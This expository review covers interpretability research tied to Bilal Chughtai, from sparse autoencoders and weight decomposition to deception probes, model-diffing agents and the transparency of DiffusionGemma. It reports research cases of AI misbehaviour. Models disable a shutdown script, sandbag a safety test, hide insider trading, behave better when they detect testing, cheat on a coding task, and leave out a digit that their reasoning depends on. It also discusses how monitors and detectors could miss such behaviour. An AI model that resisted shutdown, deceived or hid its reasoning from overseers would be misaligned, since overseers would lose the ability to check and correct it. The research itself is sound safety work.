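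The most interesting objection was that the mismatch may not matter. If an autoencoder finds "red square", people have learned something useful even if the model handles "red" and "square" separately, and they can work out the rest from the model's later computations. The reply from Bushnaq and Chughtai's side was that the same defence would work for raw neurons, which represent the activations perfectly, and that working out the model's features from its later computations is the whole job, so anyone who needs that step has conceded that the mismatch matters. This is a good answer if the aim is to reverse engineer a model, but it is less convincing if the aim is to learn which human concepts a model represents, which the commenter said would already be amazing.

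Another commenter thought that weights alone could never show whether a model is safe, since the same weights might be safe on one kind of problem and dangerous on another. In reply to a question, the authors agreed that the post did not contain a conclusive argument against the usual approach, and pointed out that the title said only "may be". They also accepted that sparse autoencoders sometimes find the separate features, when keeping them separate is sparser.

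### Decomposing weights instead

The post suggested using information from several layers at once, or splitting up the weights directly, which Apollo was already trying. Apollo's first method divided a network into components that add up to its original weights, with only a few needed for any one input. Each component was as large as the whole network, so the method was practical only for toy models.

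Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) used much smaller pieces in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*. They did most of this work at Apollo before moving to Goodfire, an interpretability company. Each piece belongs to one weight matrix, reads one direction in the incoming activations and writes one direction in the output. A separate function estimates how important each piece is for a given input, from 0 to 1. Training then multiplies each piece by a random number between its importance and 1, and requires the network to still give the same output. This leaves a piece rated 1 intact but can shrink a piece rated 0 by any amount. Training also penalises high ratings, so a piece should keep one only if the network needs it. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes this method as a more practical way to pursue the first method's goal.

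In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied the method to a small but real language model with 67 million parameters. They replaced the random shrinking with a search for the most damaging combination. They found that the model used about 10,000 pieces in total and needed about 205 of them for each word or word fragment. Many pieces had recognisable roles, such as responding to forms of "to be". Giving the method room for up to eight times as many pieces hardly changed the number it used, whereas the activation-based methods in the comparison kept splitting features to fill the extra room. Bushnaq and colleagues attribute this difference to the shrinking test, because if the method created several specialised copies of one piece, the supposedly unneeded copies could switch back on and spoil the output.

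This is the best support so far for the alternative Chughtai and Bushnaq proposed, but it is far from complete. With all the pieces switched on, the copy predicted text as well as the original had after 82% of its training. With only the pieces rated above zero, it did as well as the original had after about 12%. A longer search for damaging combinations also broke the copy, even though the search could alter only pieces the method had rated as at least partly unimportant. And 67 million parameters is very small compared with the models people use.

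Cammarata, who also works at Goodfire, drew nearly the opposite conclusion in October 2026. He suspects that individual neurons are already interpretable, in which case researchers may not need to decompose anything. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, he treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate halves and estimated that about 90% of these halves had one main function. About 7% had two related functions, and he could not yet explain 2 to 4%.

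His colleagues tested parts of this more formally in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). Ablating the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they studied in a newer Qwen model raised its loss by only 2.9%. Given a written description of a neuron, a judge model identified with 95% accuracy whether a passage or a random piece of text would activate it. The first result looks less impressive across other models, where there would be many neurons to read even if each were legible. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same rise in loss in 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, but the number needed for each word or fragment still grew, from about 14,000 in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 286,000 in the largest.

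Chughtai's 2024 work helped make factual recall an argument against studying single neurons. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, confirmed that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. But those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a fact spread across many neurons can still be interpretable.

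Cammarata's hypothesis doesn't refute the 2025 post, because a neuron can have a clear description and still be one of ten whose combined output is what the model uses. Tigges and colleagues deal with this partly by tracing what drives each neuron and what later neurons do with its output. That goes beyond the activations of one layer, as Chughtai and Bushnaq had asked. The hypothesis is a stronger challenge to sparse autoencoders, which would lose much of their purpose if the original neurons were already good enough.

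### Linear probes for deception

A linear probe detects a single property, so it doesn't require splitting up the network. To build a deception probe, researchers collect honest and deceptive responses, run the model on them and record the activations at some layer. They choose a weight for each activation so that the weighted sum is high for deceptive responses and low for honest ones. The probe calculates the same sum on new text and flags the text if the sum passes a threshold.

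Sharkey and colleagues saw two main difficulties with probes. Someone has to define the concept well enough to label the training examples, and the probe finds only a correlation. It might respond when a model recognises deception in a story as well as when the model is deceiving someone. They thought such a probe could still be useful because it would detect the model deceiving someone, but only if the correlation held in situations unlike the training examples.

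Apollo was a good place to test this because it had both interpretability researchers and experience getting models to deceive. In February 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai, Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn published *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. They studied Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, and tried two simple training datasets for the probes. One paired instructions to be honest with instructions to be deceptive, and the other contained responses to short role-playing scenarios.

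The tests were more realistic than the training data. In one, Llama played a stock trader that used an illegal tip and hid this from its manager. In another, it deliberately did badly on a safety evaluation. Depending on the test set, the probe scored a deceptive response higher than an honest one 96% to 99.9% of the time. With the threshold set to give false alarms on 1% of ordinary chats, it caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses.

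That is a strong result for a probe trained on such simple examples, but the four researchers acknowledged that the probe was still not good enough to rely on. It missed up to one deceptive response in 20. A false-alarm rate of 1% would also mean 10,000 mistaken alarms in a million ordinary chats, which somebody would have to check. Because those chats had nothing to do with deception, the rate could be higher in honest conversations about lying or fraud. Measuring such errors requires reliable examples of a model being deceptive and honest, a problem Chughtai returned to at DeepMind.

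## Interpretability work on Gemini at Google DeepMind

Chughtai joined Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Nanda, when it was giving up full reverse-engineering as its main aim. Chughtai, Nanda and six colleagues explained why in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025. In the new approach, which they called pragmatic interpretability, researchers choose work by its measurable use on safety problems, not by how fully it explains a model.

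### Why the team changed direction

The eight researchers wrote that they were disappointed with the progress they and others had made towards complete explanations. Sparse autoencoders still made large errors when they rebuilt a model's activations, with no sign of these going away. Ablations were hard to interpret because other parts of a network often compensate for the one a researcher removes. Meanwhile, models had started to do things that mattered more for safety, such as recognising that they were being tested, and researchers could study this behaviour without a complete explanation of the model.

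The team cited its own work as a cautionary example. For much of 2024, its members designed sparse autoencoders that reconstructed activations more accurately while using few entries at a time. They could measure the improvement, but nobody knew how small the error had to be for an autoencoder to be useful. They learned more by testing autoencoders on a practical task. They had predicted that a probe built from a few autoencoder entries would work better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary probe, but it mostly didn't. Autoencoders did help them find things they hadn't thought to look for, such as an internal signal for whether a model has any information about a person or place. The team still rated autoencoders highly for that purpose but cut back its research on improving them.

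A proxy task is an objective test that researchers can run on today's models, and success on it should be evidence of progress towards a larger goal, which the team calls a North Star. Their main example came from Anthropic. The rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's usual alignment tests had dropped to 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to calculate a direction in the activations that corresponded to being tested. When they subtracted it while the model ran, the rate rose to about 8%. In this example, the North Star is to stop future models from behaving differently in tests, and the proxy task is to suppress that difference in a model that already shows it.

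The team acknowledged a weakness in this example. The direction might also contain something related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it could have caused the misconduct it seemed to reveal. They doubted that this had happened but thought researchers should check for it. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from around the same time, Nanda (2025) used the same example to argue that simple methods can beat complex ones.

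The team therefore tries the simplest methods first, even if they don't involve activations. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems and sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished. The researchers read its written reasoning and found that it seemed confused about which of two instructions to follow. When they added to the prompt that shutdown took priority, it always complied. Palisade, another research group, later found that some Codex models, which specialise in programming, still occasionally resisted shutdown under the clearer instruction. Confusion may therefore not explain every case.

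More open-ended projects get a time limit, ideally about two weeks. Researchers can follow their curiosity until then, but should usually move on if they cannot find a proxy task that confirms what they think they have learned. The eight denied adopting this approach to prove their usefulness to Google. They wrote that they had a lot of autonomy, and that people outside the large AI companies, including Buck Shlegeris and Stephen Casper, had argued for something similar.

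### The case for full understanding

Four days later, Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defended the older aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025). He compared partial methods to debugging a program by making it print messages. Each message gives a little information, and the programmer can easily form the wrong picture from them, whereas a debugger often shows at once that several assumptions were wrong. He thought the difference would matter most when two explanations predict the same outward behaviour, as they might if a model were secretly working against its developers.

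Gao also expected AGI to look very different from current models. If developers know why a safety method works, they have a better chance of predicting whether it will work on the next system. Otherwise, they may find out only after it fails.

He disagreed that ambitious research lacks good feedback. Researchers can replace a feature's activations with the values that a written explanation predicts, then measure how much worse the model performs. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests of this kind, so there is plenty of room to improve. As evidence of progress, he compared newer work with the GPT-2 circuit that Chughtai and Miller had examined in 2024, which contains over two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each. Gao and his colleagues had since explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But they trained new models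 with few connections to do this, so the comparison does not show that anyone can explain an existing model so simply.

One commenter replied that full understanding was probably impossible because a large model contains more detail than a person can hold in mind. The commenter added that if the ambitious aim is only to get more reliable answers to particular questions, it is unclear how it differs from the pragmatic one. Another commenter thought that pragmatic tools would eventually reach a limit. Developers who find a warning signal and train a model until it disappears may only teach the model to hide the problem, whereas a deeper explanation might let them correct the cause. That is a good reason for some researchers to continue with the ambitious programme, and Nanda's team did not ask them all to stop. It called reverse-engineering one bet among several and argued that the next researcher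 choosing a project would probably do more good with a pragmatic one.

Other critics objected to asking for a route to usefulness in advance. A commenter on the DeepMind post wrote that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. Bau (2025), in *In Defense of Curiosity*, compared pragmatic interpretability to making spectacles in Venice. Spectacles were enormously useful, but Galileo discovered the moons of Jupiter by pointing lenses at the sky when there was no practical reason to. A reader replied that Galileo was already trying to settle a great scientific question, and Bau added this to the text. The revised story is easier to reconcile with the team's advice because Galileo had a definite question in mind, but it still counts against a strict two-week limit. The eight admitted that they disagreed about how much curiosity-driven work to do.

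Nanda has been more pessimistic elsewhere. The podcast host Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with him, reported that Nanda thought the field's most ambitious vision was "probably dead". In December 2026, Lindsey described a similar shift towards pragmatic work in Anthropic's interpretability team. Goodfire's results on weights and neurons that year gave the ambitious programme more support than it had when Nanda's team wrote, but nobody has come close to fully explaining a frontier model.

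### Finding clear examples of deception

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers do not yet have the examples they need to test a deception detector. Lewis Smith and Chughtai contributed equally to the paper. It focuses on strategic deception, in which an AI system systematically tries to give someone a false belief to achieve something. To label an example, a researcher has to know what the model believes and what it is trying to do.

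One difficulty is telling strategy from habit. A dog may learn to whine at the door because whining gets it into the garden, without any idea that its owner now thinks it needs the toilet. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may be following a learned rule rather than trying to make Alice believe anything. If the dog keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical, habit becomes the more likely explanation. Researchers can test a model in the same way, by varying the prompt and checking whether its behaviour depends on what the other person seems to believe.

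Role-play can also make it unclear whether a model is being dishonest. MASK, a widely used honesty benchmark, includes a prompt in which the model is a Secret Service agent guarding classified material under the White House, and the US president asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that everything was secure, but it also described its rigid posture and the adrenaline in its veins, as a novelist would. MASK would count the answer as dishonest, although Gemini may have been writing fiction that it expected the reader to recognise as fiction. Smith and colleagues asked four Google models whether such prompts resembled real use. All except Gemma judged most groups of MASK prompts much less plausible than prompts from real applications. When asked what job the writer of a MASK prompt probably had, Gemini 2.5 Pro very often answered AI safety researcher.

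This criticism applies to Chughtai's own work at Apollo. In the insider-trading test, the prompt assigns the model an elaborate persona as a trading bot called Alpha. The Apollo probe may therefore have detected a model playing a deceptive character, which is not necessarily the same as a model trying to deceive its user. The probe's high scores remain valid, but they are weaker evidence about the danger that motivated the research.

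A prompt can also change what a model appears to believe. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, Alibaba's model. They found it very difficult to make Gemini drop this identity without convincing evidence against it or something close to a jailbreak. With the MASK prompts, telling Gemini that it could stop role-playing almost always made it drop the role. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect as telling it that it was Qwen, which suggests that it was not just obeying instructions. If Gemini believed it was Qwen, its claim to be Qwen was honest, and a benchmark that labelled the claim a lie would penalise a detector that correctly classified it as honest.

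Smith and colleagues considered several ways round these problems. The most straightforward is to use cases in which a model writes in its reasoning that it intends to deceive. Those labels are usually clear, but a detector tested on them might only recognise deception that a model puts into words, and a future model trying to avoid detection would have good reason not to do that. Looking for known falsehoods instead of deceptive intent makes examples easier to produce, but researchers still have to decide what the model believes and whether fiction counts. Deception detectors might still work, but a high score on the existing tests is weak evidence that a detector would catch a scheming model.

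### Agents that compare models

Model diffing avoids some of these problems because the researcher only has to find how two models differ. The name comes from software, where programmers review the changes to a program instead of rereading all of it. Anthropic's interpretability team popularised the term, according to the LessWrong topic page *Model Diffing*. Chughtai had earlier worked on crosscoders, which are sparse autoencoders trained on two models at once to show which features the models share.

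*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf and colleagues, 2026) found that a language model comparing two models' answers performed about as well as a method based on sparse autoencoders, and typically found more abstract differences. But a fixed set of prompts can miss rare behaviour. In Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* (June 2026), Chughtai and his team described an agent that writes its own prompts.

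The agent is a language model whose task is to find a consistent difference between model A and model B. It sends both models a prompt, receives up to five answers from each, and uses them to decide what to try next. It has at most ten turns and is instructed to assume that the models are identical until it has strong evidence otherwise. It never sees the models' private reasoning. The researchers ran it 50 times for each pair, with a different starting prompt each time.

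Some of the differences were trivial, such as how often a model used emojis, but others were more useful. Gemini 2.5 Pro often added a suicide helpline to its refusals when someone asked about weapons or violence, while Gemini 3 Pro did so only when the person mentioned self-harm. When asked for a story about a brave member of some profession, Gemini 3 Flash always made the hero a man and often named him Elias Thorne, while Gemini 2.5 Flash varied the hero's name and sex. These findings held up when the researchers spot-checked them, though another Gemini model had picked out the most interesting ones.

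The team then tested the agent on differences they had created themselves. Given two identical models, the agent rarely reported a difference. In a harder test, one model received a secret instruction whenever a prompt met some condition, for example to reply in French if the prompt was under 30 words long. The agent concluded that the model switched to French for prompts under about 175 characters, which is nearly the same rule. It was generally better at finding what had changed than at finding which prompts triggered the change.

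Comparing two models helped most with subtle changes, such as indenting Python code by two spaces instead of four or writing answers 10% longer. An agent that could see only the altered model almost always did worse, because two-space indentation doesn't look odd on its own. In one run, it missed the indentation and instead reported that the model called every dog and cat Barnaby.

The agent failed on a version of Gemma, Google's family of open models, that other researchers had trained to assume its user was a woman. It reported that the altered model gave shorter answers, used less formatting and was less likely to mention that it was an AI, but it never found the planted behaviour. The team attributed the failure to the test model, whose training had changed many things at once. This is partly fair, since several of the reported differences did seem to be real. But training often has many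 side effects, so an auditor looking for one dangerous change would face the same difficulty.

### Where Gemini's safety behaviour comes from

Developers train models like Gemini in stages. Pretraining teaches the model to predict text, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains it on example responses, and reinforcement learning rewards it for good results. *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, a Google DeepMind paper also from June 2026, attributes most of Gemini's safety-relevant behaviour to pretraining and SFT together. The team had expected the later stages to account for more of it.

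The researchers took versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been pretrained and trained them on Gemini's usual SFT examples. They then compared these models with the released versions, which had gone through every stage of training. The tests covered harmful requests, harmless requests that looked harmful, moral dilemmas, and whether a model detected that it was being tested. In another test, models had to make a program run faster, and the researchers measured how often they cheated. The researchers also ran both versions on 50,000 anonymised prompts from real users. The SFT-only and released models behaved very similarly across these tests.

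This suggests that SFT is a good place to intervene, but one reader pointed out that the experiment did not separate the effect of SFT from that of pretraining. Another reader suggested that Google's reinforcement learning might be bad at teaching safety. The comparison cannot rule that out, because it only shows what the later stages did to these two models. The team warned against applying the finding to other companies' models or to future versions of Gemini.

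In a follow-up post, *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?*, the Google DeepMind team reported that deleting SFT examples that show unwanted behaviour, the obvious way to intervene at this stage, often works surprisingly poorly. The team examined seven possible reasons, using traits that Gemini already had after SFT, such as confusion about dates and negative emotion.

### Reading a model that revises its whole answer

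Much of the team's work depends on reading what a model writes while it reasons, and Chughtai's 2026 posts as bilalchughtai also cover how training can affect whether models reveal that reasoning. Google released DiffusionGemma in June 2026, and its design could have made its reasoning harder to read. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall et al., 2026) investigated whether it did. Chughtai, one of the paper's three primary contributors, ran the experiments on how much of the model's computation is hidden and how well another model can monitor it, and wrote many parts of the paper.

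An ordinary language model writes one token (a word or word fragment) at a time and cannot change earlier tokens. DiffusionGemma starts with a block of random tokens, called a canvas, and revises the whole canvas repeatedly until the text settles. Between revisions, it passes on the current tokens and, for each position, a list of numbers that blends the model's guesses. If the model gives "cat" a probability of 60% and "dog" 40%, the list is 0.6 times the numbers that represent "cat" plus 0.4 times those for "dog". People can read the tokens but cannot immediately read the blends.

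Chughtai's team measured the hidden computation by its opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of calculations that never passes through something a person can read. If the blends are unreadable, the upper bound for DiffusionGemma is 608,016 steps, 28.6 times the 21,235 for the matching Gemma 4 model. If people can read the blends, the bound falls to 23,571 steps, 1.1 times the Gemma 4 figure. The larger figure assumes the worst case of 48 revisions. The model usually needs 12 to 16, so the gap would be about a third as large.

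Engels and colleagues tested whether the blends are readable. They removed the information about every token with a probability below 3% and found no loss of performance on tests of programming, mathematics and science. On 800 prompts from real conversations, more than 85% of the remaining tokens matched or resembled a word at the same or a nearby position in the final text, even at the first revision. The blends therefore seem to consist mostly of guesses about the answer. The standard for a match was fairly generous, since "nearby" covered ten positions in each direction and a token could qualify by being similar to any of the words there.

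The monitoring tests were also reassuring. A second model read DiffusionGemma's reasoning and answers and tried to infer how it had reached them, for example whether a change in the prompt had influenced it. The second model did about as well as with Gemma 4, even though DiffusionGemma's reasoning was shorter. However, most of these responses filled several canvases, which DiffusionGemma writes in order, much like an ordinary model, so the tests could have missed reasoning that was harder to follow within a single canvas.

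The researchers did find unusual reasoning there. They asked how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, and told the model to give its answer before its explanation. It first wrote 9, worked through the explanation further along the canvas, then changed the answer to 8, the correct number. An ordinary model would have had to finalize its answer before writing the explanation.

Chughtai helped discover another example, which is more worrying for anyone who reads only the final text. The researchers asked for a sequence in which each number depends on earlier ones, with the word "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. DiffusionGemma sometimes wrote the 3, used it to calculate the later numbers, and only then replaced it with "Gold". The final answer therefore left out a digit that the calculation needed. A monitor could recover it from the intermediate versions, but checking every revision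 would take much more work.

Engels and colleagues cautioned that DiffusionGemma's transparency might come from how Google trained it. More reinforcement learning could make the blends harder to read, and a larger canvas could let a future model do all of its complex reasoning in one place.
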